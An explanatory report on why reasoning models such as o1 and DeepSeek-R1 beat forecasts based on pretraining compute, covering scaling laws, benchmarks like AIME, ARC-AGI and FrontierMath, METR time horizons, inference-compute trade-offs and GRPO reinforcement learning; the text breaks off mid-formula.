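# How reasoning models outran forecasts based on training scale, 2024 to 2026

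## Scaling laws, reasoning models and the tests in question

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, after training that rewarded it for steps leading to correct answers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced one called o1 on 12 September 2024. The scores in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) included a large jump in mathematics. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), an exam for the strongest high-school students in the United States, o1 solved 74% of the problems with a single attempt at each, where the company's earlier model GPT-4o solved about 12%. (A table at the end of the post has GPT-4o lower still on single attempts, at 9.3%.)

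Forecasters already had a method for predicting a model's test scores from the amount of computation used to train it. The method did not account for OpenAI's two changes, a second kind of training and more computation when the model answers. This report examines what people had forecast, what o1 and its successors did, and whether the results held up when outsiders ran the tests. It also examines how large the gap between forecasts and results was, why it opened, and what forecasters did differently afterwards. Answering these questions requires understanding one formula, a handful of terms and a few tests.

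### Pretraining and the scaling law

Developers build a large language model in stages. The first and usually the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text. The loss measures its prediction error. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next, and developers average this over text kept out of training. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 15% would have a loss of about 1.9. No model can reach a loss of zero on ordinary text, because the next token is not fully predictable.

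Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens of training text. Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

A scaling law connects the two quantities. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that, when a developer spends the compute in the best proportions, the loss falls as a power of it:

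$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here C is training compute and C_c is a constant, about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop-days, where one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The formula gives a loss of 1.88 at 1,000 petaflop-days and 1.68 at 10,000. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, which raises the typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token from 15% to 19%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. C_c depends on how the developer splits text into tokens, so only the ratios between losses mean much.

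The return is small but very regular. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a fit of the form L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and c is the loss that remains because text is partly random. The company fitted this formula to runs that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4 and fixed its prediction shortly after the large run began. The prediction was very close to the final loss. Such forecasts are very useful to a developer about to spend a fortune on one run.

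The law does assume compute well spent, and people disagreed about what that meant. Given ten times the budget, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that both should grow in equal proportion, by a little more than three times each. They traced the difference largely to the earlier team's training schedule, which had the same length for every model and so made short runs look worse than they needed to be. Their own formula keeps the two ingredients apart:

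$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. To check the formula, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as its older model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

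So test scores could already rise without more compute two years before o1. The compute-equivalent gain compares such improvements with plain scaling. It is the factor by which pretraining compute would have to increase for the old method to match the new one. This is easy to apply to Chinchilla, because the old and new methods differ only in how they split the same amount of compute. It is much harder to apply when the new method does something that pretraining does not do at all.

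### What the loss leaves open

The loss is an average over every token of ordinary text, very little of which is mathematics, whereas a test marks whole answers right or wrong. If a problem has ten steps and a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 11% of such problems. At 90% it solves 35%, and at 98% it solves 82%. Steady improvement on the steps therefore produces a steep rise in the score, and the loss does not determine where that rise begins.

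A model with a given loss can also do well on one test and badly on another. GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam. On the AMC 10, one of the school contests that lead to the AIME, OpenAI reported a score of 30 out of 150, which is lower than the score for leaving every question blank.

Researchers had already described the difficulty of predicting a model's abilities from its scale. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) contrasted the predictable loss of large models with their unpredictable specific abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined abilities as "emergent" if they are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so nobody could predict them by extending the smaller models' scores. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained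 Elusive?* (2024), on the same difficulty, appeared three months before o1.

*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that totals over many tasks follow compute fairly smoothly, while scores on single tasks vary a great deal. The totals were regular enough to forecast from. A scale-based forecast adds a second step to the scaling law by fitting past test scores against pretraining compute and extending the curve to models that nobody has built yet.

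### Reasoning models

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Before o1, models that had only been through ordinary training could already produce one on request. For example, OpenAI prompted GPT-4 for chains of thought on grade-school word problems in 2023.

The change was reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning lets a system try things, scores the results and adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reasoning training, the model attempts problems by writing chains of thought and is rewarded for chains that end in a correct answer. This requires verifiable tasks, whose answers a program can mark right or wrong, because there are far too many attempts for people to check.

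Before reasoning models, developers had used reinforcement learning on language models with a different reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward reflects which answers people prefer. This training made models more helpful but not noticeably better at exams. On the multiple-choice questions in OpenAI's 2023 tests, GPT-4 did equally well on average with and without it. On that evidence, it was sensible in 2023 for forecasters to ignore everything after pretraining, but that simplification stopped working with reasoning training.

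Inference compute is the computation a model uses while answering. A user can raise it by letting the model write a longer chain of thought, or by collecting many attempts and picking one, for instance by majority vote. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy on the AIME rose smoothly with both more reinforcement learning and more time spent thinking, and wrote that the limits on scaling this approach differ substantially from those on pretraining. A reasoning model's test score therefore depends on how much inference compute it uses, and a comparison that leaves this out can be very misleading.

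The ten-step calculation above also no longer holds, because it assumes that any mistake makes the final answer wrong. OpenAI reported that o1 learned through its training to recognise and correct its mistakes, and to try a different approach when the first one fails. A model that can do this may solve long problems without being very reliable on any one step.

### The tests

Most of the evidence comes from three types of test, the oldest of which is competition mathematics. MATH contains 12,500 school contest problems with short final answers, sorted into five levels of difficulty. By September 2024 the leading models did so well on it that OpenAI no longer considered it useful for telling them apart.

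The AIME is harder. It has 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it and a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so a difference of one or two problems between models means little, but the step from 12% to 74% is about nine problems.

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world championship for school students, contestants instead write full proofs for six problems over two days. Judges can award partial credit, but a correct final number earns little without the argument behind it.

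ARC-AGI-1 is a set of grid puzzles that François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The longer name and successor versions came later. Each task gives a few pairs of small coloured grids, each pair consisting of an input and an output. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new input. In a simple case, the rule might be to colour the inside of every hollow shape yellow. Only an exactly correct output grid counts.

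Chollet made the 1,000 tasks by hand. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes their aim as a fair comparison between people and machines that does not draw on language or schooling. The tasks rely on knowledge that Chollet considered close to innate, such as what an object is, how to count, and how things are arranged in space. He also required that neither the solver nor its developer see the evaluation tasks beforehand, because a developer who had seen them could build in the answers.

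People find these puzzles fairly easy. Chollet expected a typical person to solve most of the evaluation set without practice. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports that people average 64% on the public evaluation set, which is somewhat easier than the hidden one. The paper also questions whether a model that outscores people has acquired the kind of abstraction Chollet had in mind, since a high score does not show how the model solved the puzzles.

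FrontierMath, by contrast, consists of math problems that almost nobody finds easy. Epoch AI launched it in late 2024 with funding from OpenAI and help from mathematicians, who numbered more than 70 according to *Thinking Machines* (2025). The mathematicians wrote new problems, so that none could have appeared in a model's training text, and made the answers hard to guess.

Tiers 1 to 3 contain about 300 problems, from advanced undergraduate to early graduate level. Tier 4, added later, has 50 problems that professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote as short research projects, according to a description from Epoch quoted in *AI co-mathematician* (2026). In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a mathematician who contributed to Tier 4 recalls that the main requirement was for each answer to be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits, however abstract the question. This allows automatic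 marking but leaves out proofs, so a model can get full marks for a correct number it reached through weak reasoning.

According to the notes to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, 43% of the original problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% of those in Tier 4 contained errors. Epoch has since issued a corrected second version. Because the errors made a full score on the first version impossible, Epoch rescales scores from 2024 and 2025, so a raw 25% on Tiers 1 to 3 becomes about 44%.

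All of these tasks are verifiable except the Olympiad's proofs. Verifiability makes tasks convenient both for testing and for reasoning training, so one would expect the largest gains on tasks like these. How much of the gain carries over to work that no program can mark is a separate question.

### Two measures across tests

Individual tests saturate. A model that scores 95% and a much better one that scores 97% look alike, and a test that was far too hard for 2023 models may be trivial for 2026 models. Two measures are designed to avoid this problem.

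The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Epoch takes its method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. The method estimates models' capabilities and tests' difficulties together, on a scale where a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale by placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) at 150. On ARC-AGI, a model at 140 should score about 25% and a model at 150 about 72%.

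Epoch does not use compute to calculate ECI, so a plot of ECI against training compute can show models leaving the old trend. But Epoch uses each model's best result across its settings, including thinking time, so a reasoning model's ECI usually reflects a lot of inference compute.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures their capability in human working time. It pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

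The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), used 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script among four file names, took people seconds. One of the longer tasks, an eight-hour job, was to speed up a program that tests trading strategies by moving its work to a graphics processor. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

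A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, which the model usually finishes much sooner. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares that person to a new hire or a freelancer with little knowledge of the project, and the tasks are self-contained and marked automatically. People often misread the number as meaning that the model can work unattended for two hours, or that it can do whatever an experienced employee does in that time.

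The same proportional increase in time horizon can also require different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 models on the 228 tasks of METR's enlarged suite. They found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, the time a person needs for a task has almost no bearing on how hard it is for a model. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This matters for dating any acceleration, because a model's horizon can rise through the 2-to-30-minute range with little improvement in ability.

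METR calls time horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its enlarged suite has too few tasks of that length. In November 2026 it released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that one task was to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

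## Up to mid-2024: how test scores were forecast from training compute

In June 2023 David Owen of Epoch AI forecast test scores from training scale and then measured how far off the forecasts were. He used results for 36 models of different sizes from 11 then-recent architectures, with a roughly 100,000-fold range in training compute. The models were scored on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied language tasks with a harder subset called BIG-Bench Hard, and on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

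### From model size to a predicted score

The method first uses a scaling law to estimate a model's loss from its number of parameters and training tokens. Compute alone would be a poor starting point, because models like Gopher and Chinchilla get different results from the same amount of compute.

Owen then converted each loss back into compute, using the amount a developer would have needed to reach that loss with the best possible split between parameters and text. He called this scaled compute. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, shows how large the correction can be. It has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their formula (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), its loss comes to

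$$1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(1.75\times10^{11})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(3\times10^{11})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00$$

The shortage of text accounts for about four fifths of the avoidable loss. By the same formula, a model with about 15 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens would also have a loss of 2.00, but would need only 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. So GPT-3 belongs on the graph at about a third of the compute OpenAI used to train it.

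Once all the models share one axis, the forecaster fits a curve from scaled compute to test score. The usual choice is an S-curve, because a score cannot fall below zero or rise above 100%. In its simplest form it is

$$p(C) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b\log_{10} C)}}$$

Here p is the score, C is scaled compute, b sets how steeply the score rises, and a sets where the rise happens. Owen preferred forms with few parameters because he usually had only tens of data points per task. To measure the error, he left out the models with the most scaled compute, fitted the curve to the others, and compared its predictions for the left-out models with their actual scores.

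In an invented example, a model with 10²² FLOP of scaled compute scores 20% on a test and one with 10²³ scores 35%. Replacing each score p with its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), turns the S-curve into a straight line. The two log-odds are −1.39 and −0.62, so ten times the compute adds 0.77. Adding 0.77 again gives 0.15, which is a score of 54% at 10²⁴ FLOP. Further steps give 71% at 10²⁵ and 84% at 10²⁶. If the 10²⁴ model scored 60% once trained, the forecast would be 6 percentage points too low.

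Owen found the same average error when forecasting scores on a whole collection of tasks one order of magnitude ahead in training compute. The error grew as he extrapolated further. For individual tasks, the error was under 10% in more than half of cases but far larger in some, especially for tasks marked as multiple choice. Even so, the method predicted scores on individual tasks better than chance or a simple average did.

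He estimated that, if the trend continued, BIG-Bench scores would pass 80%, which he took as human level, at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of scaled compute, 100 times what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. He put the chance of reaching that score by 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at about 90%. A forecast like this was useful to governments and companies because it was based on a quantity they could track.

Owen also warned that data from weak models alone give little indication of when scores will start to rise steeply. By the same arithmetic, if the two small models score 1% and 2%, the forecast for a model with three orders of magnitude more training compute than the second is 14%. If the second scores 3% instead, a difference that could easily be noise, the forecast is 47%.

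### Finding better inputs

Part of the difficulty comes from how multiple-choice questions are scored. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced it in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* using five families of fairly small models, of up to about 13 billion parameters. Their main illustration was ARC Challenge, a science exam unrelated to ARC-AGI. On about 90% of its questions, the correlation between a model's pretraining compute and the probability it gave to the correct answer was above 0.75.

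That probability is not used directly as the test score, though. Scoring first discards everything the model might have written apart from the listed options, and rescales the options' probabilities so that they add up to one. After this step, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. The answer then counts as right if the correct option has the highest probability, which weakens the correlation further. Suppose a model gives the correct option 40% on a question with four options. It is right if each wrong option gets 20%, but wrong if one of them gets the whole remaining 60%. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting how the model divides probability among the wrong options, as well as how much it gives the correct one.

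Schaeffer and colleagues argue that averaging over many questions does not cancel out these fluctuations. Owen's results partly support this, since his worst errors were on multiple-choice tasks. But he could still predict scores on whole collections of tasks to within about 6 points, so the effect must be fairly modest at that level.

Another weakness of raw compute is that developers differ in how well they use it, and not only in the split between parameters and text. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, got around this by putting measured ability on the horizontal axis in place of compute. They collected the scores of 77 openly available models, from 21 families, on a set of standard tests. A statistical technique called principal component analysis then looked for the few weighted averages of those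 scores that capture most of the differences between models. Three were enough for about 97% of the variation, and the first, close to an average of all the tests, captured nearly 80% on its own. The method has two linked equations:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f \qquad\qquad \sigma^{-1}(E_m) \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha$$

S_m is a short list of numbers that describes the ability of model m, and C_m is the model's training compute. In the first equation, ability rises steadily with the logarithm of compute within each family f, at a rate θ_f that differs between families. In the second, E_m is the model's error rate on a harder test and σ⁻¹ is the log-odds from the worked example. All families share this second equation, so a forecaster can fit it to many models at once.

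The three researchers fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Meta's smallest Llama 2 model, and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. The predictions were good on tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, such as unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers. Scores on these tasks followed a smooth S-curve as ability increased, and the weak models' scores were enough to predict where they would rise. Predictions based on training compute instead of ability were much worse. On two tests of agents, in which a model has to take many actions in a row, the researchers could predict GPT-4's score from clearly weaker models.

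When Ruan and colleagues published in May 2024, they also fixed their predictions for models that did not exist yet, which is rare in this field. They then checked them against 20 new models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up on the emergent tasks. They stopped collecting new models on 1 September 2024, eleven days before OpenAI announced o1.

The approach is harder to use for forecasts several years ahead, because a forecaster can place a model on the ability axis only after it has been trained and scored on the easier tests. For a planned model, the forecaster has to use the first equation and assume that the developer will keep turning compute into ability at the same rate.

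Developers who control the whole training recipe can make that assumption safely. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) refines the older approach, although it was published in December 2024, three months after o1. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and used them to predict the scores of two larger models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Together the small models took less than 1% of the compute of the two large ones, and all of them had the same architecture and the same mixture of training text.

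Their first step uses the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, but for the loss on a test's correct answers instead of the loss on general text. Their second step is an S-curve from that loss to accuracy:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b$$

The fitted k is negative, so accuracy rises as the loss L falls. The four constants are different for every test.

For the 13-billion-parameter model, the forecast on MMLU was 51.3% and the actual score was 51.6%. On four of the eight tests the errors were about 2 points or less. On the other four they averaged 6.9 points. The largest error was on ARC Challenge, where the forecast was 52.7% and the score was 63.8%, because the first step predicted too high a loss and the second predicted too low a score for a given loss. Bhagia and colleagues also left out two tests from the start because the small models' scores on them did not rise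 steadily with scale, so the overall results make the method look slightly more accurate than it is.

### What the forecasts held fixed

All these methods extrapolate only to more pretraining and assume that everything else about the model stays the same. Bhagia and colleagues enforce this by using one recipe throughout. Ruan and colleagues allow different recipes but give each model family its own constant rate. Owen's scaled compute corrects for a bad split between parameters and text, but not for anything a developer might do after pretraining.

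The way the model answers is also fixed. In the studies by Bhagia and Schaeffer and their colleagues, the examiner looks at the probability the model gives to each option and takes the most likely one as its answer. The model writes nothing, so it has no chance to work through the question, and forecasters cannot use the results to predict how it would do with more time.

Ruan and colleagues are a partial exception because they forecast scores separately for different ways of answering. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they fitted one curve for direct answers, another for answers with a chain of thought, and a third for a majority vote, in which the model wrote five chains and the most common answer was chosen. They could predict all three from weak models. The gap between the chain-of-thought and direct curves widened as models improved, while voting added less. Their fits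 thus included chain of thought, the main ingredient of o1's answers, a few months before o1. But their equation had no variable for the length of the chain or the number of attempts, so they could not use it to forecast the effect of increasing either a thousandfold.

These studies covered collections such as BIG-Bench and MMLU, or tests of similar difficulty. None forecast a score on the AIME or ARC-AGI, and FrontierMath did not exist yet. So when people say that a reasoning model beat the compute-based forecast on competition mathematics, they usually mean a forecast reconstructed afterwards by extending the trend in earlier models' scores.

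Such a reconstruction can support the claim that o1 was far above the trend on the AIME, but any exact figure for how far depends on assumptions made afterwards. GPT-4o's 12% and o1's 74% are about 3.0 apart in log-odds. With the invented slope from the example above, 0.77 per tenfold increase in compute, plain scaling would need about 9,000 times as much compute to close that gap. With a slope twice as steep, it would need about 95 times as much. The starting point is also uncertain, since 12% is less than two problems, in the low range that Owen warned about.

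### The exchange rate between training and thinking

Other researchers had varied what these forecasters held fixed. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, did so with Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens to connect their own two sides of the board. He trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the search can be larger or smaller during play than it was in training.

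Jones found that for each tenfold increase in training compute, a player could use about 15 times less compute while playing and still play equally well, until its search had shrunk to a single position. Conversely, a player could make up for ten times less training compute by searching about 15 times more.

Jones was surprised that the two figures were so close, because he had expected compute to improve play much more when used during a game than in training. His explanation was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in every position that could arise. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws for language models, suggested measuring the trade-off between the two kinds of compute.

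A year later, *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) used Jones's data to forecast playing strength from inference compute. The extrapolation matched the strength of a program that trained with a fixed search size and then played with larger ones. So a method for forecasting from inference compute existed two years before o1, but only for a board game.

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, brought the question to language models. They compared five techniques, including pruning (removing parts of a trained model), chains of thought, and sampling many answers and keeping the best. Their estimates for models like GPT-4 depend strongly on the task:

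| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that do not need specific facts | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks with step-by-step reasoning, or that split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks where checking an answer is cheap and many attempts can run side by side | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

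The trade in the last row is possible because repeated attempts raise the chance of success. A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500. This only helps if something can identify the successful attempt, such as a program's automatic tests or a proof checker. When answers were hard to check, the same technique reduced training compute only about tenfold, while using nearly 30 times more inference.

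The two authors concluded that with enough inference compute, a lab should be able to make a model perform like one larger than any in existence, at least on some tasks. That conclusion holds up well today. They expected models run this way to stay expensive and limited to internal use or a few customers, because a company with millions of users has a strong incentive to keep each answer cheap.

MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a later check on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. One model needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that a model with ten times its training compute reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many tokens, near the lower end of the first row. (MIRI gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but its token counts work out to about 1.2.)

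Villalobos and Atkinson had seen the largest trades only in coding and formal proofs, and they doubted that many economically important tasks would allow trades that large. They thought that combining techniques would rarely save more than two or three orders of magnitude of training compute. They had no estimate for chains of thought, the technique that OpenAI later scaled up.

### Gains after pretraining

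The forecasts also held fixed the techniques applied after pretraining. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated the compute-equivalent gain of a range of these techniques, meaning how many times more training compute would be needed for the same improvement. Usually they could only give a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model further trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 took about 20 times the compute to train, so the gain from tools on those tests was at least 20.

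A selection of their estimates shows how uneven the gains were:

| Technique | Where the gain appeared | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a chain of thought | many tests | over 9 | none | 10 times |
| Sampling 100 answers, with a second model choosing the best | a mathematics test | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
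| Further training on carefully cleaned science and mathematics text | mathematics tests | over 67 | 10% | unchanged |
| The same, plus a majority vote over many answers | two mathematics tests | over 2,000 | 10% | over 64 times |
| Training on human examples and preferences (InstructGPT) | following instructions | over 3,900 | 0.31% | unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate, though they trusted the general picture. They measured gains in pretraining compute, so a gain is huge wherever scaling helps very little. A 2,000-fold gain on a mathematics test can mean that the technique is very strong, that scaling does little for mathematics, or both. The same technique may not help at all on another test. InstructGPT's training, for example, did not help at all on many standard language tests.

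One method in the survey resembles reasoning training. A model wrote coding puzzles and solutions, a program checked the solutions, and the developers trained the model further on the correct ones, using about 0.04% as much compute as the original training. As in later reasoning training, automatic checks determined what the model learned from, but this method didn't use reinforcement learning.

Davidson and colleagues noted that such techniques had received little attention in the forecasting literature. They expected researchers to keep finding new ones and combining them, and advised developers to leave a safety buffer when judging whether a model is dangerous, because later techniques might make the same model considerably more capable. But they could not say how the gains change as models grow, or how large the gains are when techniques are combined. A forecaster would have needed to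 know both to include the techniques in the S-curve.

In *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) projected AI progress by adding up three trends. He expected spending on compute and better algorithms to each add about half an order of magnitude a year. The third trend, which he estimated only roughly, was "unhobbling", his word for removing the limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has. His earlier examples of this included reinforcement learning from human feedback and chains of thought.

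According to *Situational Awareness Summarized Part 1*, Aschenbrenner expected one of the next gains to come from giving models more time, or more tokens, to think before answering. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later post on a personal blog, quotes him asking what would happen if a model could use millions of tokens to think. Of the people discussed here, he came closest to describing what OpenAI announced three months later. The blog post calls his framework unusually well calibrated, but that is easier to say in hindsight. The framework measures progress in orders of magnitude of effective compute and compares the result to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so it is hard to test against a score on a particular exam. Aschenbrenner also treated unhobbling as a series of separate steps on top of the two steady trends, with no rate to extrapolate.

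The last of this work appeared in August 2024, a few weeks before o1. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked when a developer should let a model think longer instead of training a bigger one. They had a version of Google's PaLM 2 answer each of 500 test questions from MATH 2,048 times, then sorted the questions into five groups by how often the model got them right.

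They then compared two ways of spending extra inference compute. The model could revise one answer several times, or write many independent answers while a second model, trained to judge each step, searched for the best. Revision tended to suit easier questions, where the first attempt was usually on the right track. Hard questions often needed a new approach, so starting over was more likely to work. Choosing the method by difficulty matched the results of the standard approach, sampling many answers and picking the best, with as little as a quarter of the compute.

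Snell and colleagues mainly compared a smaller model given extra inference compute with a model about 14 times larger that answered straight away, keeping total compute equal. The smaller model often did better on easy and medium questions. On harder ones it did better only if it had few questions to answer relative to the size of its training run, because thinking uses more compute with every question, while pretraining happens once. On the hardest questions extra thinking helped very little, and more pretraining was the better use of compute. The comparison somewhat favours the smaller model because it leaves out the compute needed to work out how difficult each question is.

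The evidence in August 2024 suggested that inference compute could replace a fair amount of pretraining on problems a model could already sometimes solve, but not on problems beyond its ability. Snell and colleagues had reason to treat this conclusion as provisional. They had to train PaLM 2 specially to revise and check its work because even strong commercial models lacked those skills, and they expected developers to build them directly into future models.

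## September 2024: o1 and reinforcement learning on chains of thought

Within weeks of the paper by Snell and colleagues, OpenAI announced o1, a model that could revise and check its own work. OpenAI credited o1's gains to a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" that taught the model to use its chain of thought. It published little else about the training, leaving out the rewards, the starting model and the amount of computation. It also hid o1's chains of thought and showed users only a summary, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

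DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published a full training recipe four months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in Nature in September 2025. DeepSeek trained two models. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reasoning training, so it shows most clearly what that training does. R1 had extra training stages that made its output more readable and useful.

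### How reasoning training works

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic, and each had an answer that a program could check. The 26,000 mathematics problems, for example, end in a number, an expression or an equation. DeepSeek left out proofs because it is hard to check whether they are correct.

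One round of training goes as follows:

1. The model writes 16 separate attempts at each of 32 questions. A fixed prompt asks it to reason first and then give its answer.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code against a set of tests. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
3. The program scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same question.
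4. An update to the model's parameters makes the high-scoring attempts more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely.
5. The updated model starts on a new set of questions.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 rounds for R1-Zero, which comes to about 5.3 million attempts.

The scoring in step 3 comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier methods trained a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt was likely to turn out. GRPO uses the group's average instead:

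$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and A_i is the attempt's score, or "advantage". This score depends only on how the attempt compares with the others in its group, so developers who use GRPO often sample many attempts per question, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

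Suppose the answer to a question is 204 and four of the 16 attempts reach it. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one scores about −0.58. Other groups come out like this:

| Correct attempts out of 16 | Score of each correct attempt | Score of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
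| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none |

A rare success gets a very high score and a rare failure a very low one. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. (The standard deviation is also zero, so a tiny constant is added to avoid dividing by zero, as in the version of GRPO in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).) Reasoning training can therefore only build on problems that the pretrained model already solves some of the time. DeepSeek says V3-Base had plausible solutions to choose from because its pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code.

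Step 4 then adjusts the parameters θ to increase this quantity, averaged over all the questions and attempts:

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_{KL}, \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{old}(o_i \mid q)}$$

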